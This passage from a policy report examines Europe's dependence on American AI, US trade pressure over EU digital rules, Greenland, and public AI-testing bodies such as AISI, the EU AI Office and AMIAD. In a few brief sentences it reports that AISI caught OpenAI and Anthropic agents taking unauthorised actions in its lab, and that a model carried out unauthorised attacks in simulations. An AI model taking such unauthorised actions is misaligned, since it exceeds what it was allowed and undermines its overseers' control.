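Without a fallback, such as a second supplier it has already tested, the government gives up its rule even though retaliation would probably never have come. A fallback makes retaliation less damaging, and better relations make it less likely. In this example, either is enough for the government to keep its rule.

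The fallback could still be a bad investment. A government that stands firm keeps a rule worth 10 and loses 7.5 on average, so it ends up 2.5 better off than if it had given way. If the fallback cost 20, the government would need eight such disputes to recover that. Better relations would gain it only 2 per dispute but might cost much less, although an election abroad could undo them.

The result also depends on how much the rule is worth. If it were worth 5, the government would give way with or without the fallback. If it were worth 20, the government would stand firm either way, but the fallback would save an average of 4.5 per dispute (0.3 × 15) and cover its cost by the fifth dispute. A fallback can therefore be most valuable when it doesn't visibly change policy.

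Real disputes are more complicated. Strictly, p should count only the extra risk from standing firm, because a government that expects to be punished whatever it does loses nothing by resisting. Giving way may also encourage further demands. A good fallback may reduce p as well as c, since there is less point in threatening a government that can cope.

### Tariffs, visas and the EU's digital rules

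American pressure on the EU's digital rules is the longest-running test of these ideas. It is aimed mainly at the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other online harms. American officials complain that the thresholds in the Digital Markets Act catch almost only US companies.

American officials have mainly used tariffs to put pressure on the EU over its digital rules. Trump threatened new ones in September 2025, according to European Newsroom, after the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. In November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, offered a "cool" deal on steel and aluminium, which faced a 50 per cent American tariff, if the EU rolled back its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation", according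 to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). In December Washington imposed travel bans on Thierry Breton and four civil society leaders.

In April 2026, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the United States and the EU were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever", according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank. But a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States in late June, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country that taxed American companies' digital services, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*.

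On 23 July the Commission fined Google another €890 million. Greer responded that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026)). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Trump announced a formal investigation into the EU's trade practices the next day. In October the administration warned again that it would not lower steel tariffs unless Brussels softened its enforcement, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

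American officials threatened to restrict Europeans' access to the United States, for goods, services or people. These threats did not include withholding American AI, cloud services or weapons. JD Vance came closer to a military threat in September 2024, before he became vice-president. Discussing the EU's treatment of the social network X in an interview, he suggested that American support for NATO should depend on Europe's respect for free speech.

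One of the trade threats involved a European AI company rather than Europe's access to American AI. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office said it could impose fees or restrictions on foreign services, and Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral among the European companies it named. A successful European AI company gives Europe a fallback, but if it sells in America, it also gives Washington something to restrict.

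The Commission knew the risks but mostly stood firm on enforcement. From April 2025 to July 2026 it fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million, X €120 million and Google the two sums above, about €4.7 billion in all. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the call for an investigation two days before the July fine. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, defended the rules as democratically adopted and promised to protect Europe's "tech sovereignty" (Bloomberg, *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules*, 2025).

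The Commission was less firm about the laws themselves. A week before Lutnick's visit, it proposed simplifying the EU's rules on data protection and AI. Eunews (2025) wrote that the package "already winks at US multinationals". American pressure may have contributed, but European companies also wanted lighter rules. In July 2025, dozens of them, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act. The Commission would probably have proposed some version of the package without Trump, though perhaps with different contents or at a different time.

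This dispute shows that Europe can depend heavily on American technology and still fine the companies that supply it. It provides little evidence about weaponised interdependence in the strict sense, because Washington applied pressure through its market and its borders rather than through control of a network hub.

### Greenland

The crisis over Greenland was shorter and more serious. Trump wanted the United States to acquire the island, an autonomous territory of Denmark. In January 2026 Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the UK said they would send troops there. On 17 January Trump threatened all eight with tariffs of 10 per cent from 1 February, rising to 25 per cent by June if they did not support an American purchase (CSIS's *Why Economic Coercion Over Greenland Would Backfire*).

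The explicit threat was again about trade. There is no good evidence that Washington also threatened to withhold technology or military supplies, though Trump did not rule out taking Greenland by force until his speech at Davos on 21 January. Denmark flies American F-35s and relies on NATO for its defence, so it could have had reason to worry about losing spare parts or protection even if nobody mentioned them.

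In response, the European Parliament suspended its approval of the trade deal, and the Commission was ready to reactivate tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, including aircraft and bourbon, according to ORF America's *Trump's Greenland Reversal*. Macron wanted to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU retaliate against economic pressure with a wide range of measures. Hours after his speech, Trump withdrew the tariff threat, citing a "framework" on Arctic security agreed with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. A defence agreement settled the crisis in September.

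*On Greenland, Europe stood up, Trump blinked* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that many EU officials concluded that pushing back works. It may have worked, but Trump faced other pressures in the same four days. His threat over Greenland set off a mass market sell-off the day before he dropped it (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump finds a ‘solution’ to Greenland crisis*). Atlantic Council's *By taking a win on Greenland* adds Danish and Greenlandic resistance and unhappiness in Congress to the possible causes. Brookings points out that falling markets had also made Trump retreat from his "Liberation Day" tariffs in spring 2025, and thinks that coordinated opposition and sliding markets constrain him together. The effects of European opposition and the markets are hard to separate because investors were partly reacting to the prospect of European retaliation.

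A simpler explanation under the decision rule is that Europe stood firm because v was very large. Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations says in *The week Europe fought back* that the dispute was about sovereignty, "not just economics". He also says people in Washington thought Europe was weak and had shown it the year before. If he is right, giving way in 2025 made the next demand more likely, so the earlier concessions did more harm than it seemed.

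Greenland is therefore good evidence that dependence does not stop European governments from defending something they value this highly. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary disputes, such as whether to tighten a privacy rule, where governments have less reason to take the risk. The day after Trump's retreat, Besch (2026) warned in *The Greenland Episode Must Be a Lesson for Europe and NATO* against returning to "asymmetric reliance, dressed up as partnership". Her advice is compatible with the officials' lesson, because a readiness to retaliate may make threats less likely, and relying less on the United States would mean Europe suffered less harm if it defied them.

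### Concessions made in advance

Both disputes became public because Europe refused something. Concessions that Europe makes before a dispute starts leave little trace, so the public record will make Europe look more willing to resist pressure than it is.

The best candidate for such a concession is a tax on large digital companies, which the Commission had considered as a source of revenue for the EU's next long-term budget. In July 2025, during the last weeks of the trade talks, the Commission left the tax out of its plans, Bloomberg's *EU Proposes Corporate Tax, Ditches Bloc-Wide DST in New Budget* reported. Heise's *Success for Trump* interpreted the omission as a signal to Washington, which had recently threatened Canada over a similar tax.

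The digital tax returned to the EU's agenda in November 2026, when António Costa, the president of the European Council, included it in his budget proposal. Von der Leyen said after a summit that it had "broad support" (The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026)). According to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, many countries had become less wary of a clash, partly because Trump's party had lost the midterm elections. An EU diplomat thought resistance no longer added much risk because much of what Europe feared from Washington had already happened: "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" In July, the United States had already put duties of at least 10 per cent on about 60 trading partners, including the EU (Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*).

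Leaders who drop a tax when they fear Washington, and revive it when they fear it less, seem to be making a concession in advance. The main alternative explanation is the need for revenue. According to the headline of Euronews' *EU budget* (2026), Costa proposed the tax alongside further spending cuts to break a deadlock over the budget. A government short of revenue may accept a tax it disliked a year earlier. Both explanations are probably partly true.

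The tax is also far from becoming law. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) reports that negotiators aim to discuss the detailed directive in 2027. Ireland and Malta oppose the tax, and Sweden objects to new EU-wide taxes on principle. EU tax laws need the consent of all 27 governments, including whichever has most to lose from American retaliation. The Commission can fine Google on its own authority, which may be why the fines continued while the tax stalled. Reducing Europe's average dependence therefore might not help much with decisions that require unanimity if one or two governments remain very exposed.

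Comparing countries is another way to look for hidden concessions. The Centre for European Reform's *In transatlantic trade talks* (2025) notes that Canada withdrew its digital tax to restart trade talks with Trump, while Britain refused to give up its own. Britain relies heavily on American technology and intelligence, so that dependence alone cannot explain the difference. Canada's much greater reliance on the American market is a likelier reason.

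Officials sometimes admit that dependence in one area affects their decisions in another. In July 2025 Šefčovič defended the EU's trade deal with the United States, which accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most European goods, by saying that it was also about security and Ukraine. He had an interest in making an unpopular deal look necessary, but his remark is still some of the best public evidence that military dependence has affected a European decision outside defence. No official of similar rank seems to have said that dependence on foreign AI has had such an effect.

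Supporters of the autonomy argument should be careful about claiming hidden concessions. If they treat every retreat as proof of pressure and every silence as proof of an unseen retreat, no evidence could count against their argument. They should at least back a claim about a particular concession with an earlier draft or a proposal that later returned, as they can for the digital tax.

### What restrains the other side

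American companies need their European customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about 29 per cent of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024. The law firm Steptoe warns that in a continuing fight over technology, American suppliers risk a shrinking EU market and higher compliance costs, while the EU could lose productivity. In an article featured by RealClearWorld in April 2025, Farrell and Newman told companies such as Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI that getting close to Trump was a commercial risk.

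Suppliers' interest in keeping foreign customers gives Europe some protection, but only indirectly, because the company loses the revenue while the government makes the decision. In June 2026, Anthropic had to switch its models off despite having strong reasons to keep its foreign customers. Suppliers can lobby against an order, which reduces the chance of retaliation, but they cannot guarantee that it won't happen. Europe also has its own means of pressure, such as its hold on chip-making equipment.

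Threats also lose force when ignoring them has little consequence. ITIF (2026), which supports American retaliation, conceded in July that it had hoped the prospect of an investigation would be enough to make the EU change the Digital Markets Act. Five months after Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff, European leaders were openly discussing the kind of tax he wanted to prevent. If Washington wants them to believe the next threat, it may have to carry one out, which would also hurt American importers and exporters.

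Carrying out threats weakens a country's leverage in the longer term by giving others a reason to reduce their dependence. Farrell and Newman observe that when the United States decided to shut the Chinese company ZTE out of global supply chains, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They expected the biggest danger to American power to come from allies, who are the most capable of building alternatives and had not previously seen a reason to. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, written six years later, Farrell and Newman describe the United States as discovering what it is like to be the target of such pressure.

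Some European officials have made this argument in Washington, but the delay before any sales are lost weakens it. A ministry might need five years to replace an American supplier, so the US government can get its concession now and leave a later administration to deal with the lost sales.

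## Why governments want AI experts of their own

A government can hire AI experts long before it could replace an American supplier. These experts could tell ministers how much damage losing a service would do and whether a proposed fallback works, though they could not stop the US government from cutting the service off.

Paul Timmers, a former European Commission director who now studies digital sovereignty, divides strategic autonomy into capabilities, capacities and control. Capabilities are what a country knows how to do. Capacities are the resources it has for doing those things, such as chips, factories and money. Control is the authority to decide how those skills and resources serve the country.

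A country can have one of these without the others. Suppose a ministry runs an open-weight model in a domestic data centre that it owns. It has capacity and a good deal of control. But if nobody on its staff can retrain the model or work out why it has started to make mistakes, the ministry has to call a company, which decides how soon to fix the system and what to charge. Buying more chips would not help. Equally, excellent engineers can do little with a downloaded model if they have no computers.

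### Four jobs for public experts

In-house experts can help a government judge a supplier's claims before buying. A company might tell a welfare agency that its fraud detector is right 98 per cent of the time. But if one benefit claim in 100 is fraudulent, a program that never flags anything is right 99 per cent of the time. Without an official who knows to ask how many frauds the product caught and how many honest people it accused, the agency may buy something worthless.

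Military buyers face the problem for longer. Sylvia, in *Public–Private Relationships in European Defence Tech*, describes a shift towards contracts under which armies pay for continuous updates, maintenance and technical support. Where few companies compete and switching is expensive, the supplier can dictate terms and lock the buyer in. Sylvia also lists eight things that governments may mean by sovereignty, including where the data sits, whose law applies and whether the service can be interrupted. A ministry that cannot distinguish between these may pay extra to store data at home when it was actually worried about losing updates.

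Even a government with good engineers can spread them too thinly. IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026), a joint report by French government inspectorates, found that departments were separately building tools for common tasks such as summarising and translation, each relying on its own budget and skills, with no real pooling of resources.

Consultants can do much of this work. For a one-off purchase, hiring a firm to test the product and read the contract may cost less than keeping a permanent team. The ministry still needs someone who can brief the firm, notice if it also works for the supplier, and remember its findings when the contract comes up for renewal. If the supplier changes the product every few weeks, a single review soon goes out of date.

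Governments want to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and has made its tests harder as the models improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. AISI could recognise this as a change because earlier models had failed the same exercise.

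Without in-house AI experts, a government has to rely on the developer, which knows the model best but also wants to sell it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Testing also carries risks. In August, AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its lab. By October, AISI had changed the security of its tests and acknowledged that more work remained.

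Consultants are a weaker option than in-house experts. Private evaluators may have the skills, but they often need a developer's permission to test its model and may want that developer as a client later. Tests involving weapons can also draw on classified information, which a state shares only with people it has cleared. AISI recruits some of its staff from British intelligence agencies.

Governments want AI experts of their own partly to enforce rules on companies that know more than the regulator. The EU AI Office got its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as an escalating sequence. The office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, with access that may include source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case,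 withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

Each stage of regulating AI depends on knowledge. An official can't notice that a document is missing without knowing which ones should exist. If a company says its safeguards stop 99 per cent of attacks, somebody has to ask which attacks it tried. A regulator that doesn't recognise a poor answer lets a dangerous model through, and one that misunderstands a good answer may restrict a harmless model and then lose in court. Powerful governments can also get this wrong. Lawyers doubted that the American order against Anthropic in June covered the service it was meant to stop.

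Outside experts can help with the evaluation. The AI Office can appoint some from its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But Christoph warns that few people outside the companies that build frontier models are qualified to assess them. Officials also have to choose which cases to open, decide what counts as a breach and defend their decisions in court. A consultancy with clients in the industry would be badly placed to do that for them.

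**Negotiating international standards.** Technical details can decide what a standard means. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 30 per cent of attempts, roughly Mythos Preview's rate (three successes in ten attempts). If a standard allows one attempt per test, the model will fail to complete the attack in most tests. If it allows ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If diplomats agreed to forbid the release of any model that "can complete" the attack, without specifying the number of attempts, the same model could be permitted or banned depending on how it was tested.

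A delegation with no engineers may not see why the number of attempts in a test matters, and will tend to accept whatever method another country brings. Britain has gained influence by bringing its own method. DSIT, the British science and technology department, says that Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, has become an international reference point. DSIT is promoting its own institute with this claim, but governments that use Inspect do avoid having to design their own software.

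Negotiation is probably the job that outside consultants are least able to take over. They can draft proposals and explain the arithmetic, but they cannot make concessions on a government's behalf, and other delegations have less reason to build relationships with people who may be gone by the next meeting.

### The AI Office, AISI and AMIAD

Three European bodies organise this expertise in different ways. The AI Office is mainly a regulator, AISI is a research and testing institute with no power to regulate, and AMIAD, France's defence AI agency, develops AI for the French armed forces.

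| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | AMIAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Enforce the AI Act on general-purpose models; encourage trustworthy AI | Test advanced models and research their risks | Develop and introduce military AI |
| Staff | More than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit | More than 100 technical staff | About 300 planned by 2026 |
| Budget | €46.5 million (2025 figure) | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | €300 million at its founding |
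| Computing power | Secure EU testing platform due by the end of 2026 | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion | Classified supercomputer near Paris |
| Access to models | Can demand it by law since August 2026 | Voluntary agreements with developers | Builds its own tools and uses Mistral's models under a ministry contract |

The budgets are not directly comparable, because the bodies do different work and the figures come from different years. The staff figures need similar care. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen said most of the safety unit has a technical background. So AISI has at least twice as many technical people as that unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the safety and compliance units in August, and the Commission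 expects to offer the two units about 40 more posts during 2027. Even then, they would fall well short of the 200 that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed for them.

AISI's funding advantage may shrink. According to DSIT, AISI's annual budget will fall by 9 per cent after 2025/26 and then stay flat until 2029/30, while inflation and competition for researchers continue. Its advantage in computing power should be more secure, provided its priority access to Britain's public research computers works in practice.

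In Timmers's terms, AISI is strong in knowledge but has no legal control over the models it studies. The AI Office has more legal control than the other two but too few people to use it fully. AMIAD comes closest to having all three, within a narrow field. Its staff work directly for the ministry that uses their software, and its supercomputer has no connection to the internet. But the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the machine, working with the French operator Orange, so French engineers still depend on foreign suppliers to replace it.

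### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the company chose 12 American technology companies as its main partners and gave access to another 40 organisations. Within a week, AISI had tested the model and published its results. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it had learned how the model worked but had not been able to test it.

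European governments and institutions spent much of the spring asking for access to Mythos. The news site TNW reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for it too after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems used by European banks. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament pressed Virkkunen to obtain access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying the Commission would make sure to get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

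Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos around the end of May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* traces the offer to a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. An ENISA official said at the time that the agency had no active access, because the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. Even so, accounts often describe the offer as the moment ENISA got the model, as PYMNTS did later in June.

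Even the offer came late, for several reasons. Anthropic had started with companies whose software it wanted to secure. The EU had no testing body with AISI's record, and it could not yet compel a developer to provide a model. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. The legal position was less clear, because under EU guidelines even a developer's internal use of a model can sometimes count as placing it on the market.

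The American export-control order then interrupted the talks, and Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations even after the order ended, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, for defensive purposes only. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

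About 15 weeks passed between the San Francisco meeting and that announcement. The order was in force for less than three of them, so it does not explain most of the delay. Techzine reports that the two sides argued for months over the nature and scope of the access. Informal American pressure may also have contributed after the order ended.

Britain also had a setback in September. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test the model before release, although it gave comparable American organisations access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

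| Model | AISI (UK) | ENISA (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested it within a week of the announcement | No access in April |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Helped to test the safeguards of Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model | Began testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Tested it before release | Access about a week after release |

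### Expertise, diplomacy or nationality

Expertise best explains what happened in April. Britain and Germany are both close allies of the United States, but only Britain had an institute that specialised in testing frontier models and had worked with Anthropic before. General cybersecurity skill was evidently not enough, since Germany's BSI has plenty of it.

The experience of British banks supports this reading. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reports that they were still waiting for access six weeks after Mythos first caused concern. The banks and AISI are both British and had the same diplomats, so neither nationality nor diplomacy can explain why AISI got access first. The comparison is imperfect, because the banks wanted to use the model to check their own systems, whereas AISI could give Anthropic useful findings about the model itself. Andrew Bailey, the governor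 of the Bank of England, blamed the banks' delay partly on a process involving the US administration, which suggests that nationality already mattered in May.

From June onwards, nationality explains access to the models better than expertise does. The order applied to every foreigner, however competent, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. AISI was no less expert in September than it had been in April, but it lost its early access to Mythos 5.1. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If CAISI was among the American organisations that received the model, the body he considers more capable was left out.

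The case for diplomacy is weaker. Downing Street failed to win an exemption in June. ENISA's offer followed weeks of European lobbying, but CPO Magazine reports that on 2 June Anthropic announced it was adding 150 organisations in about 15 countries. Lobbying may have won ENISA an earlier offer, or the agency might have been included anyway.

None of these explanations accounts for OpenAI's dealings with ENISA. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it got GPT-6 Astra. ENISA was the same European agency, with the same expertise, when it dealt with both companies, so part of the difference must come from the companies' own policies. Part may also come from the products, because OpenAI released Astra to the public and Anthropic kept Mythos restricted.

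The law may also have helped, since ENISA got access less than six weeks after the AI Office gained the power to demand models. But TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. On this evidence, expertise can help a public body get early access if the supplier's government doesn't object, but it offers little protection if that government does. This conclusion is based on only a handful of decisions, most of them by one company.

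### Pay, recruitment and emigration

The AI Office has struggled to hire the people it needs. In autumn 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that recent vacancies offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. That is good pay for a university researcher, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

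The AI Office's latest vacancies are open to a narrow field of applicants. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), applicants must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a general selection test. Contracts initially last one year and can run for at most six. If the rules stay the same, a specialist hired in 2027 would have to leave that post by 2033, taking their experience of inspecting frontier models with them.

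AISI had more freedom to hire, since it can pay above normal civil service rates and recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It could not match the companies' top salaries either, so its other advantages must have helped attract them. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, credits a deliberate attempt to free it from bureaucracy.

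The EU could copy some of this, perhaps by letting non-citizens work on public models while reserving sensitive cases for citizens. A defence agency such as AMIAD has better reasons than the AI Office to restrict jobs by nationality. At the AI Office, the rule excludes an American or Indian researcher who already lives in Brussels and would take the job.

There is less evidence about researchers leaving Europe. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that sought-after experts often move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, also writes that the EU has a smaller pool of AI talent and that higher salaries abroad draw skilled people away. Neither gives a count of departures, so their accounts support the claim that Europe loses researchers, but not that the loss is growing.

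The few known moves by public employees go in both directions. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from AISI to the AI Office, and Simon Möller had joined the office from Google. Interesting work in Brussels can evidently attract some people who could earn more elsewhere, but it is doubtful that it can attract enough of them to supervise every large developer.

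### Experts without a model of their own

Critics of the British approach argue that expertise is worth little to a country with no frontier models or large computing resources. AISI can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees and Washington does not object. After the decision on Mythos 5.1, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may come to see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, thinks an institute that depends on developers' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and wants testing to be mandatory.

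Expertise alone does not guarantee early access to AI models. AISI had about as much expertise as any public body in the world, but it did not get early access to Mythos 5.1. A European institute with the same skills would face the same problem unless it also had a model, a market or a law that American companies could not ignore.

Government experts are also useful without early access to AI systems. An official checking a fraud detector needs the product on offer, not an unreleased prototype. Researchers can download open-weight models and test them without anyone's permission. They can also buy access to closed models after release, as long as the service remains available. In all these cases, in-house experts make it harder for suppliers to mislead the government, even if they have no influence over the company's next release.

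Expertise can also make a country worth consulting. The Trump administration has considered rules for vetting AI models that partly resemble the British approach. Britain has no frontier developer comparable to the American ones, so its influence probably comes from the quality of AISI's work. The relationship has also continued despite one missed model. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release that same week, and in late September the institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

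The AI Office has the opposite problem to AISI. Since August, it has been able to fine companies that refuse to let it evaluate models they offer in Europe. A company that wants to keep its European customers will probably comply, so the office will need enough staff to work out what a model can do before the next version replaces it.

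## Where Europe depends on foreign AI and what its planned laws would change

Even with a full staff, the AI Office would spend much of its time inspecting models developed outside Europe. Europe's dependence varies widely across the layers of the AI supply chain, which the most cited figure in the debate does not show.

The European Commission's 2023 report on the Digital Decade, its programme of digital targets, says that the EU relies on foreign countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness repeated the figure and spread it further. The number appears to come from the Digital Dependence Index, which Maximilian Mayer and Yen-Chi Lu built at the University of Bonn. The index scores countries from 0 to 1 by comparing foreign with domestic supply across several kinds of technology. If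 that is the origin, the 80 per cent is an average of very different ratios, not a share of spending. The figure also does not measure dependence on AI in particular or identify which suppliers could cut Europe off.

The EU spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American IT products and services, according to its new open-source strategy, as quoted by Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. That total covers everything from office software to databases, so it is a poor measure of how much the EU depends on American AI.

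The table gives a rough picture by layer. The times are estimates, and they assume that Europe has the money and the will.

| Layer | Europe's position | Main foreign suppliers | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but almost no leading AI chips | Nvidia, TSMC, South Korean memory makers | Ten years or more |
| Data centres and cloud | About 15 per cent of its own cloud market | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | About a year for one service; ten years or so for the market |
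| Models | One well-known developer, behind the frontier | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Weeks to switch to a weaker model; years to match the best |
| Military applications | Several capable companies, few systems in use across whole armies | Palantir and the makers of American weapons | A few years for software; decades for aircraft |

### Chips and cloud

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run large models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. No European company sells a competitive alternative in large numbers. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the EU was on course to hold 11.7 per cent of the global chip value chain by 2030, short of its 20 per cent target. Much of Europe's share is in chips for cars and industrial machines. TSMC and three European partners are building a factory in Dresden, but they planned it to make such chips,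 using older production methods than AI chips need.

Europe's one great strength in chipmaking is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But these machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some say over who can buy them. To replace Nvidia, Europe would need a good chip design, software that programmers are willing to use with it, and a factory that can make the chip.

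In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have let ten EU members buy AI chips freely but capped sales to the other 17, including Poland and Austria. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

The European Commission reports in its CADA proposal that EU providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stagnated since. Three non-EU hyperscalers hold over 70 per cent. The market grew quickly over those years, so European providers may well have increased their sales even as their share fell.

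These are shares of sales and do not show where the computers are. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run large data centres in Europe, so building more there would reduce dependence only if European companies controlled more of them.

A single customer can change cloud provider fairly quickly. IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026) reports that Airbus is moving some key applications from Amazon to Scaleway, a French company. Moving a whole market takes much longer, and the Commission gives itself until 2035 to raise European providers' share of it, without saying by how much.

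### Models, know-how and computing power

Mistral, the main European developer of general-purpose models, is not at the frontier. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mistral's models do not lead the open-weight category either. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a Chinese model topped one independent ranking of open-weight models on 3 December.

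That matters less for a fallback. A ministry that uses AI to summarise letters could switch to a Mistral model and notice little difference, though a cybersecurity agency would probably notice a larger one.

Most of Europe's plans to close the gap would add computing power, but evidence from Anthropic suggests that know-how may be scarcer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which the company published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, meaning that better methods have mattered more than bigger computers. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

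JUPITER, a public supercomputer in the German town of Jülich, could already do this. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, the whole machine performs about 8 × 10²³ a day and would reach 10²⁶ in four months. An AI gigafactory, the EU's name for a planned data centre with about 100,000 advanced chips, would need about a month with chips of the same type.

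A European laboratory that knew what Anthropic knows could probably train a comparable model on machines that exist today. No European laboratory has that knowledge, because the leading companies keep their best methods secret. A government can buy chips, but it can get those methods only by hiring people who have used them or by paying researchers to rediscover them.

But the calculation covers only the final training run. Before it, researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which methods work, and afterwards the company needs computers to answer its customers. JUPITER's scientific users would also object to losing it for four months. Kaplan himself called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Know-how therefore depends partly on computing power. For one good fallback model, Europe is probably limited more by a shortage of people with the right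 experience than by computing power. To keep up with the frontier every year and serve a continent, it would need far more of both.

### Military applications

Nobody seems to publish a figure for how much of its military AI Europe supplies itself. The nearest figure is for weapons in general, where the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the United States supplied 64 per cent of the major arms that European NATO members imported in 2020–24. This excludes arms that countries bought from their own companies, so it overstates the dependence of a country such as France.

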